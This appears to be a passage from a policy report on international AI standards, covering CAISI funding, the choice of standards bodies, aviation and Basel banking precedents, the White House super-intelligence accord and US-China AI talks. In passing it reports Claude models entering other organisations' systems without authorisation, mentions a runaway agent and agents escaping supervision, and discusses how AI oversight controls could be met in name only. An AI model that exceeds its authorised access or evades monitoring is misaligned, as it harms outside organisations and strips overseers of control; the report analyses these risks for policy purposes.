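IFP recommends 184 staff and assumes that each costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other expenses, which comes to $64.4 million. It adds 10 per cent for overheads, making $70.8 million, then 10 per cent of that for contracts and 8 per cent for computing, for a total of $83.6 million. Most of this pays for staff. Computing gets less than $6 million, far less than frontier companies spend. CAISI could test models with that amount, but it could not repeat much of a company's research to check whether the company had described it correctly.

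The administration asked for $27 million for 2027, which is close to the limited version. IFP estimates that a CAISI of that size could send a small team to international standards bodies but could not work AI incidents into industry standards. OpenAI wants an incident standard of this kind. A House bill would put CAISI's role into law but raise its funding only to $20 million, because a procedural rule stopped lawmakers from going higher. A broader draft that would have authorised $100 million had little chance of passing in the current Congress, according to Transformer.

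IFP advocates for CAISI and based its estimate on salaries and staffing at similar organisations, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The America First Policy Institute gave a similar range of $50 million to $100 million. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does.

In a later report on automated AI research, IFP calls $84 million a minimum and says that managing a response to full automation would probably take much more. It considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. IFP says CAISI should have a direct line to a senior official and be able to station staff inside frontier companies to see research that isn't made public. It also wants CAISI to write guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs and what level of risk is unacceptable. These guidelines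 would be close to what OpenAI wants from the international standards, and CAISI could start writing them without waiting for other countries.

### Choosing who sits at the table

Even a well-funded CAISI would have to decide whom to write the standards with. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups on responsiveness (how quickly each could write and revise a standard), legitimacy (how widely people would accept the result) and technical expertise. The ratings are the paper's own judgements, and nobody has tried the first two groups in practice.

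| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| All members of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

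The Seoul signatories are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. OpenAI's list, with the United States added, also has eleven members, but includes India and Kenya instead of Italy and the EU. OpenAI has in effect chosen the small, like-minded group, which could agree quickly and revise its work often. But China and others may reject standards written mostly by rich American allies. The paper expresses the hope that other countries would copy the standards anyway because they respect the institutes. It adds that most institutes, including Britain's, would need a wider mandate and more staff before they could take on the work.

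Including China would bring the two leading AI powers together, and according to the paper, working out how to handle incidents could build trust between them. China might not want to join a group full of American allies, so the paper also discusses talks between the two countries alone. Those would be even quicker, but they would be private and exclude companies, civil society and most of the world. The US government would also have to overcome its suspicion of how China behaves in international bodies. If the aim is to stop a race between these two countries, OpenAI's incident standard would do more good with China involved than among only governments that already share information.

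The global option uses the existing committee of ISO and IEC, which had 39 participating members when the paper appeared. One body represents each country, normally its national standards organisation, so an AI safety institute could only advise that body or supply an expert. The committee already has recognised procedures and includes countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. But most of its members lack deep knowledge of AI, and it typically revises a standard only every five years. ISO and IEC also charge for most of their standards, whereas the institutes could publish theirs for free.

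These options can be combined. The Seoul group could write a standard and then submit it to the global committee. This would keep the early work fast and give the result wider standing. But countries that joined at the second stage would receive a nearly finished text and might reasonably ask to reopen it.

### Why the traditional bodies may be the wrong ones

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi argue that traditional standards bodies should leave standards for frontier AI to others. The two Oxford researchers interviewed 50 experts, including standards writers, adopters and people in competing organisations. Their case study was fairness in large language models, and they do not claim it represents every subject.

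Interviewees respected the procedures of the established bodies but saw little demand for their AI standards. An AI company's model will still run if the company ignores a safety standard, unlike a railway company's trains, which can't cross a border unless the gauge is the same on both sides. Some firms have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but interviewees called that an exception. They also felt overwhelmed by the number of similar documents from industry groups and government institutes.

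Interviewees also doubted that technical committees could settle questions of value. The "four-fifths rule" used in American hiring treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's as a possible sign of discrimination. If an employer accepts half of the men who apply, accepting 40 per cent of the women would just pass. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. Self-improvement raises a similar difficulty. Experts can estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system, but deciding how large a chance is acceptable is a value judgement.

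Participation is unequal as well. Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, but a multinational company can place its experts on several national committees. One interviewee contrasted well-paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent, and OpenAI was not among the companies accused of dominating.

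An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to write. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that they are still slow compared with AI development and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get the standards they want. Broader participation can slow the work further, because newcomers sometimes reopen points that others had almost settled.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, through general standards for processes and management. More agile organisations, including AI safety institutes, would write the detailed, fast-changing test specifications. The two groups would need to work closely together, but Roberts and Ziosi found that links between standards bodies and the institutes appeared weak.

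### Whether the institutes would do better

The network's speed so far is not encouraging. It launched in November 2024 and finished its first best-practice document 20 months later, which is within the range for an ISO standard. Its members were not drafting all that time, and the next document may come faster. But while a single institute can test a model in days, much of that speed is lost when ten members have to agree on the method.

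The institutes do better on expertise. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Britain's institute found several of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic list in the documents accompanying their recent models, while CAISI found none of them. But to measure how much research AI does inside a company, an institute needs the company's records more than skilled testers, and an agreement to test models before release may not provide those records.

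The institutes look weakest on legitimacy. Their network has ten members, whereas the ISO/IEC committee had 45 participating countries by the time of the Oxford study. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, and the WTO formally recognises ISO and IEC as makers of such standards. A document from the network would probably carry less weight in a trade dispute until one of those bodies adopted it. More money would not fix this problem, and CAISI's duty to secure American dominance makes it worse.

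The institutes would not solve the lack of demand any better than ISO does, because a company can ignore a document from the network as easily as an ISO standard.

The division of labour Roberts and Ziosi suggest fits OpenAI's three subjects fairly well. Many industries already report incidents, so ISO and IEC could write the general reporting procedure while the institutes supplied the AI-specific categories. Measures of self-improvement will need frequent revision, so they should stay with the institutes for now. Human oversight doesn't fit neatly with either group, because a management standard can require a review but can't yet define an adequate one.

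## How international standards work in aviation and banking

OpenAI compares its plan with aviation and financial stability because countries in both fields share technical standards while keeping their own regulators. Altman had already drawn on both in July, according to SiliconANGLE, when he proposed a forum that could guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". Aviation is a poor precedent for a voluntary scheme because its standards rest on a treaty. Banking standards are a much closer match, since they have no legal force. But the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all missed the deadline for the latest set, and the EU and the UK have both held back part of it to see what other countries would do.

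### Standards under the Chicago Convention

Governments signed the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, usually known as the Chicago Convention, on December 7, 1944. It came into force in April 1947, thirty days after the twenty-sixth state ratified it, and by June 2003 it had 188 parties. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets common rules on subjects such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control.

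ICAO's Council, a group of states elected by the full membership, adopts these rules by a two-thirds vote and attaches them to the Convention as Annexes. A new rule normally takes effect after about three months unless a majority of all member states register disapproval, so a state that does nothing has accepted it.

States can still depart from a standard. Under Article 38 of the Convention, a state that finds it "impracticable to comply" or considers a different rule necessary must immediately notify ICAO of the difference, according to an EU document on EU Monitor. When the Council amends a standard, a state that doesn't change its own rules to match has sixty days to give notice. ICAO must then inform all the other members.

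This duty applies only to ICAO's Standards. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* states that countries are urged, but not required, to report differences from its Recommended Practices. Detailed operating procedures rank lower still and carry no Article 38 duty, but ICAO requires states to publish significant differences so that foreign crews know when local procedures are unusual.

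Aviation standards are flexible, but they aren't voluntary in OpenAI's sense. A country can depart from one without permission, but it is legally required to disclose that it has. If ten countries agreed that developers must report serious AI incidents within a day, and one of them then set a thirty-day limit in its own law, a rule like Article 38 would require it to disclose the change. The other nine would then know that an incident there might go unreported for weeks. The press accounts of OpenAI's proposal mention no such duty. Governments could easily promise to notify one another without a treaty, but breaking that promise would not be illegal.

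### Audits and blocked flights

ICAO audits its members because a state may not notice that it has fallen behind the standards, or may prefer to keep quiet about it. The auditors mostly examine governments, not airlines, and check whether a country has the laws, trained inspectors and procedures it needs to supervise aviation. Significant differences from the standards may prompt questions about a country's ability to provide that supervision, according to Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company.

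A country's airlines can also lose business if the country falls short of ICAO's standards. Article 33 requires states to recognise one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. If they are weaker, as Sassofia notes, other countries may refuse to recognise the documents. An aircraft can't fly international routes if no other country accepts its certificate.

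The largest markets go further and restrict foreign airlines' access. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates whether other governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico regained the top rating in September 2023. Although the FAA had found fault with the Mexican regulator, the airlines lost the business, which gave them a strong reason to press their government for improvements. The EU publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts in its airspace.

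Even with a treaty, audits and the threat of lost business, compliance is incomplete. A working paper for the ICAO Assembly describes how countries around the world have struggled to meet the start dates of certain Standards, and includes a request that the Council investigate the causes. A government that lacks inspectors can't hire and train them by a deadline just because it has promised to. Some AI safety institutes would have the same trouble with a standard that required them to test frontier models.

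### The Basel Committee

Bank regulators coordinate mainly on capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs losses. A bank that has lent $100 million and holds $8 million of capital can lose $8 million before its depositors and other creditors are at risk. Shareholders usually earn a higher return when the bank holds less capital. A country with loose rules can therefore give its banks an advantage over foreign rivals, and other countries may loosen theirs in response, and OpenAI fears a similar race in AI.

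Central bank governors from the leading industrial countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from Poland's financial supervisor, KNF. Under its *Charter*, the committee decides by consensus, and its decisions "do not have legal force". *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021), a law article, describes this as an indirect way of harmonising national laws.

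The Committee normally gives the public 90 days to comment on a draft standard. The members must then agree on it, and the governors who oversee the Committee must endorse any major decision. After that, each country puts the standard into its own law through its usual procedure. Banks have to obey the national rule, and the national supervisor can punish them if they don't. The Committee sets only a minimum, so a country may be stricter.

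Members agree to adopt each standard by a date the Committee sets and to let it review their rules. OpenAI's plan, at least as described in press accounts, includes neither commitment. The charter also expects each member to send someone senior enough to make commitments on its behalf, and some members of the AI safety institutes' network could not send such a person.

In the reviews, experts from other member countries compare a jurisdiction's rules with the standard and publish one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". In December 2014 they graded the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because the EU exempted its banks from a capital charge on many derivatives contracts with ordinary companies. The EU kept the exemption. A published grade can embarrass a government and help its critics at home, but a government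 that thinks an exception is worth the embarrassment can keep it.

### Nine years of the final Basel III package

Basel III is the Committee's response to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The governors and heads of supervision agreed its final part in December 2017 and endorsed changes to the rules on trading losses in January 2019. They wanted to make banks' risk calculations more credible and easier to compare, according to *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026), an article by the law firm A&O Shearman.

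Regulators weight each asset by its risk before working out how much capital a bank must hold against it. If the minimum is 8 per cent, a bank must hold $8 million against a $100 million corporate loan with a weight of 100 per cent. American regulators have proposed a weight of 95 per cent for all but the largest banks, which would reduce the requirement to $7.6 million. Large banks had been using their own models to estimate risk, and the new package limits how far those models can reduce total risk-weighted assets. When the limit applies in full, a bank with risk-weighted assets of $100 billion under the standard method and $60 billion under its own models must use $72.5 billion.

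The package was due to start in January 2022, but the governors postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. By May 2025 about 70 per cent of the Committee's member jurisdictions, or roughly 20 of the 28, had adopted it or were about to, according to Bank for International Settlements figures cited by A&O Shearman. The next table shows where three large jurisdictions stood in early December 2026.

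| | Most of the package | Market risk (losses from trading) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposed in July 2023 and again, in a softer form, in March 2026; final vote expected by the end of 2026 | Part of the same proposal |
| European Union | In force since January 1, 2025 | Postponed to January 2027, with temporary relief planned until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Final rules published in January 2026; start on January 1, 2027 | Standard method starts in January 2027, banks' own models in January 2028 |

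The first American proposal would have covered every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. It would have raised capital requirements by as much as 20 per cent, and the banks lobbied hard against it, according to Portfolio's Hungarian-language report *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* notes wide criticism that the draft went beyond what the Basel Committee required.

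The second proposal makes the new method compulsory only for the largest and most internationally active banks, with separate rules for others that trade heavily. It would cut the largest banks' main capital requirement by up to an estimated 4.8 per cent. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) presents it as implementing the final parts of Basel III, and Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes a move away from "gold-plated surcharges" towards international norms. The United States may still meet the standard after the cut, because its requirements may have started above the minimum. Reviewers from other countries would have to compare the final rules with the standard line by line to find out.

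Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026) that Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote by the end of the month. Banks were still asking for changes. Portfolio reports that they object to holding capital against 10 per cent of unused credit lines that they can cancel at any time. They currently hold no capital against these lines and say the change could make them offer less credit, for example on credit cards. Regulators reply that banks might not cancel the lines in a crisis.

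In the EU most of the package took effect in 2025, but the trading rules did not. The European Commission first postponed them by two years, the longest delay that EU law allowed. In June 2026 it adopted relief for another three years from January 2027, subject to objections from the European Parliament or the member governments. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* describes this as a delay while the Commission waits to see what the United States and Britain do. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* reports that the relief includes a "multiplier" for banks whose capital requirements would otherwise rise. If the new rules raised a bank's trading requirement from €100 million to €125 million, for example, a multiplier of 0.8 would bring it back to €100 million, so the bank would adopt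 the new calculation without holding more capital.

The Commission also wants permanent changes to the trading rules, known in the industry as FRTB, to keep EU banks on a level footing with American ones, as Wilkes reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (2026). It was still working on the changes on December 3, according to Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026).

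Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) delayed the use of banks' own trading models for a similar reason. It said it wanted time to consider aligning with other major trading centres, given its duty to promote competitiveness and growth. Its June 2026 consultation proposed several adjustments, but the rules in those centres kept changing. In September, *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) reported experts' view that small differences in the American rules together gave banks more incentive to use their own models.

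In the EU and Britain, the trading rules have slipped furthest, probably because trading is easy to move. A bank can book a derivative in New York instead of London, but someone buying a house in Lyon will usually want a mortgage from a bank that operates in France. AI research is closer to trading. Developers compete worldwide for the same customers and researchers, and a delay at one laboratory immediately helps the others. A non-binding limit on self-improvement would therefore face the kind of pressure that has weakened the trading rules, perhaps much more of it.

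The time involved is also discouraging. An AI standard that governments agreed on in December 2026 would reach a final American vote around the end of 2035 if it took as long as Basel III. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the American proposals for Basel III are more than 1,500 pages long and an incident scale might need only 20.

### Why countries follow standards that don't bind them

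An adoption rate of about 70 per cent is still impressive for standards without legal force. But it counts jurisdictions, so the smallest member has the same weight as the United States. It also includes countries that had not quite finished adopting the standards, and it doesn't measure how much a country weakened them in the process.

The Committee's membership is part of the explanation. Its members are central banks and supervisors, many of which write or enforce domestic banking rules, so they can often do much of the work of adopting the standards they agree to. AI safety institutes mostly cannot do this for AI standards.

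Governments also have a reason to follow standards without any threat of punishment, because doing so can attract foreign business. In *Basel 3.1*, an article that accompanied the UK rules, the PRA's David Bailey wrote that alignment with the Committee's standards supports Britain's role as a global financial centre, where firms from around the world can do business with confidence. The same motive explains some of the departures, since Bailey says the PRA adjusted the rules to support lending to small businesses and held back the trading models partly for the sake of British competitiveness.

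AI developers might have a similar reason to follow standards on their products, because a hospital or ministry may prefer a model that has passed a recognised test. It is harder to see why a customer would pay more for human supervision of the research behind a model. The customer gets the same model either way, and a loss of control would harm everyone, whether or not they had bought the model.

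### Whether the same conditions hold inside an AI company

Aviation and banking standards work as well as they do because countries broadly agree on what to measure, inspectors return repeatedly, and governments can bar violators from their airspace or markets. These conditions are only partly met for AI research that stays inside a company.

In banking, choosing a good measure of risk has taken a lot of work even after everyone agreed on what to regulate. Regulators used to set capital for trading by "value at risk", a level of loss that a bank should exceed only rarely. This figure doesn't reflect how large the losses are on the rare days when a bank exceeds it. For example, suppose two banks each trade for 1,000 days. The first loses $10 million on each of its 25 worst days. The second loses $10 million on 15 of them and $100 million on the other ten. A measure based only on the twenty-fifth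 worst day gives $10 million for both banks. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes an American proposal to replace value at risk with "expected shortfall", which averages the losses in the tail. Over those 25 days, the average is $10 million for the first bank and $46 million for the second. An AI standard could have the same flaw as value at risk if it covered how often agents escape supervision but not how much harm the worst escape caused.

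Banks also adjust their behaviour to the way they are measured. The largest American banks must hold extra capital, and the amount depends partly on how much risk they pose to the whole financial system. Some of the data come from a single day at the end of the year, so banks can improve their figures for that day. The Federal Reserve has proposed using averages over the year for certain indicators and setting the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets that got just under a threshold would then reduce its capital requirement by $1 billion instead of $5 billion. An AI company could similarly pause its automated research for the week of an assessment, or hold a model just below a threshold that triggered expensive safeguards. Averages and smaller steps would help there too, but a requirement to stop cannot be divided into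 smaller steps.

AI does not yet have an equivalent of the capital ratio because the institutes have not agreed on a unit for measuring how much of a company's research is done by AI. In September, OpenAI was still promising to advocate "compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities".

Inspection is further from being in place, although it doesn't depend on an international agreement. Basel reviewers read a country's rules and leave the examination of individual banks to national supervisors, who have the legal power to inspect their records. ICAO also audits governments, which supervise the airlines. An AI scheme could copy this, with each government inspecting its own laboratories and experts from other countries checking how well it did so. Treaty proposals modelled on nuclear inspection would go further and send international inspectors to the sites. Either approach would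 need new legal powers in the United States, where CAISI still depends on companies' consent.

National inspectors could also borrow a method from the trading rules. A bank that uses its own model has to show that the model's gains and losses closely match those from the pricing its traders use. The bank supplies both sets of figures, but it would have trouble distorting both in the same way every day. An AI inspector could similarly check a company's claim that people had approved each training run against its computing logs and its staff's working hours. If the company reported 400 careful reviews in a week when its three qualified reviewers had worked a total of 100 hours, the reviews would have averaged 15 minutes at most.

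The threat of exclusion from a market could influence a developer's internal research, even when the models involved are never sold abroad. The FAA downgraded Mexico over how Mexican authorities supervised airlines at home, without needing evidence of a problem in American airspace. A government could similarly refuse to let a developer sell any of its models until the developer opened its research to inspection. This would hurt a company that relies on sales to pay for computing power, but it would have less effect on one with patient investors or state backing.

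The greater difficulty is that exclusion works best against countries with the most to lose from it, relative to those excluding them. Mexico's airlines depend heavily on flights to the United States. The EU could accept a poor grade from the Basel Committee, and the United States could leave the final package unfinished for nine years, because other countries could hardly shut their banks out of world finance. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, the two countries that would be hardest to exclude. The EU might be able to exclude AI products, since American companies want its customers, but a company that believed it was months away from AI that could build its own successor might decide it could do without those customers.

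## The White House accord and talks between governments

OpenAI's plan depends on the American government being willing to lead and other governments being willing to follow. President Donald Trump gave the closest thing to an official answer on November 19, 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's current term for AI. He didn't mention OpenAI in the remarks that the press quoted. He may not object to most of the company's plan, since non-binding standards are hardly regulation, but a halt to fully autonomous self-improvement would be harder to reconcile with his statement.

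### The administration's case against slowing down

Trump accepts that AI has "some bad elements" and says people must manage them carefully, but he objects to anything that would slow the technology, largely because of China. When he and Xi agreed in September to alert each other to AI incidents, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

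This is a reasonable argument about cyberattacks, since a better American model can find and fix the flaws that a Chinese model would exploit. The argument doesn't apply if the danger is that the American developer loses control of its own model. A country that is a year ahead could also spend three months checking that it can control its next model and still be nine months ahead. Bessent himself thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. But if self-improvement works as Good expected, a country that waited three months might never catch up. People who hold that view will want to race even with a comfortable lead.

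The administration would rather slow China down. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

Within the United States, the White House prefers that companies police themselves. MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, favours separate rules for each sector of the economy. The declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", in line with the American position. The first such summit, in Britain in 2023, by contrast, focused heavily on safety.

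There have been large exceptions. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that on June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and that Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the government called the leading companies to the White House in early August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, but kept the rulebook private. Developers therefore face few published rules and a government that may intervene suddenly. This is an awkward basis for international leadership, because other countries can't adopt unpublished rules.

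### The four layers of the accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, eight days after OpenAI's proposal. The accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has one page of text and a separate page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (SpaceXAI in some accounts) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Huang has since left Nvidia.

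The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
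3. An external auditor or evaluator. Someone independent of the company assesses the same controls.
4. A board committee. Independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The second half of the first layer reflects the events of the summer. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

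The phrase "as intended" is the weak point, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company's policy is for people to read one in a hundred of its agents' work logs. If they do, the control is operating as intended, and the internal team and the auditor can both approve it even though nobody has read the other ninety-nine.

Listed American companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. But a financial auditor applies accounting rules that the company didn't write, a separate board inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has the same structure but no such rules or penalties. Some rules may follow, since the signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out shared safety standards, but the industry would then be writing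 the rules that its own auditors apply.

### What a broken promise would cost

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The news site IAPP took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

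Ignoring the accord does not in itself break any law. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but sets no date. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that regulators or private parties could still treat a broken public promise as an unfair or deceptive practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act if a listed company had materially misled investors. The paper adds that contracts and negligence cases could give the accord force, as they can for a technical standard, even against companies that never signed. The accord itself says that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt the layers.

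These routes mostly catch companies that don't do what they say, but they don't make companies promise more. A developer that announced a weak control and carried it out faithfully would face little risk of SEC action.

The government's other powers may matter more. After the June order against Anthropic, a developer could reasonably worry that embarrassing the president would put its next release at risk. But this pressure depends on the mood in the White House, and the accord provides no published procedure for applying or challenging it.

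### Whether the accord covers self-improvement

Neither Mascellino's summary nor Arnold & Porter's mentions self-improvement in any of the four layers. A signatory could comply with the accord while letting an AI agent design its successor, train it on the company's computers and hand the next round of research to the new model, without anyone reading the plans. The company's controls would check whether the new model was good at hacking or at helping to make weapons. The agent would not have accessed any system in an unintended way, because the company meant it to use those computers. The internal team, the auditor and the board committee could all confirm that the controls had worked.

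The accord would cover an agent that started a training run nobody had authorised, since that would be unintended access. It thus covers some of the ways automated research could go wrong, but leaves each company free to take people out of the research. A company could choose to do more, because the three areas named in the first layer are only examples. The duty to monitor alignment during training would also help in any attempt to make self-improvement safe, but the accord doesn't say how poor the results would have to be before training should stop.

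The words "training and deploying" leave another gap. A developer that trained a very capable model and kept it for internal research might argue that it had not deployed anything. All six signatories sell or release AI products or the chips behind them, so they could hardly make this argument about their whole business, but they might make it about a particular model.

### The dates set on December 3

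Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on dates for implementing the accord, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor. Announce a process for introducing the internal controls. |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place. Aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance. |

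An auditor hired by the end of December may have to wait a month for the minimum standards, and the board committee could meet to review compliance before those standards exist, though the companies promised only to "aim" for that meeting. CNA lists no date for the auditor's first report and doesn't mention any promise to publish any report.

The schedule is nevertheless fast. The last deadline falls about four months after the signing. By comparison, the AI safety institutes took 20 months to finish their first best-practice document, and the United States has not finished Basel III after nine years. Six companies can move quickly when each has to change only its own organisation and they don't have to agree on a number. A standard limiting how much research an AI system may do without a person would require agreement on a number.

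### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Trump suggested "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22. He said the word "artificial" could give the impression of something that wasn't real, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian report. A week later, on the day of the accord, he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

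Arnold & Porter's lawyers find that the order changes very little for now. It doesn't amend any statute, places no duties on private parties and has no penalties. It gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new federal definition for Congress to consider. A broader or narrower definition could change which products existing AI laws cover. The order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public.

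The new name could cause confusion in an international standard on self-improvement. Researchers have generally used "superintelligence" for a machine like Good's, which far surpasses people at almost everything. The same word now also covers spam filters in an American agency's documents. If a standard called for special safeguards on "the development of super intelligence", an American official and a British researcher could read it very differently. The White House said that Trump and Xi had both agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's state news agency still wrote "artificial intelligence" when it announced what they had agreed.

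### The US-China dialogue

The two governments had stopped talking formally about AI risk after a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, partly blame a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Later that year, Xi and President Joe Biden did affirm that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

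Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next round in November. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

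It is unclear whether the November round took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on October 8 a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry would not give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, and told the reporter to ask the responsible department. A later Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said both sides had confirmed November 27. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 doesn't seem to have counted as the round, because on November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month.

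According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese foreign ministry was vaguer. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the ministry said Xi had called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not describe a specific safety mechanism. Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement concerns weapons and military operations, so it would not affect a laboratory that let AI run its research.

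### What the incident channel would carry

If an American company's AI agent got into the control system of a Chinese power station, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A direct line could help Washington explain what had happened, but the investor Stephen Wu told AFP that "the real questions are whether the text defines an 'incident'" and who sits at each end of the line, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

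Earlier hotlines have a poor record. According to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls to Beijing went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an air collision near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries have a telephone link, but a call requires 48 hours' notice, much longer than the six hours the runaway agent was loose in the earlier invented example.

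Karson and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, propose a channel between American and Chinese civilian agencies that would stay in regular use between emergencies. The State Department could run it for the United States, with technical help from CAISI. The foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, could run it for China. The channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts, leaving arguments about blame to other forums. The two governments have so far run their AI dialogue through trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. The channel would be safer if it didn't depend on those talks.

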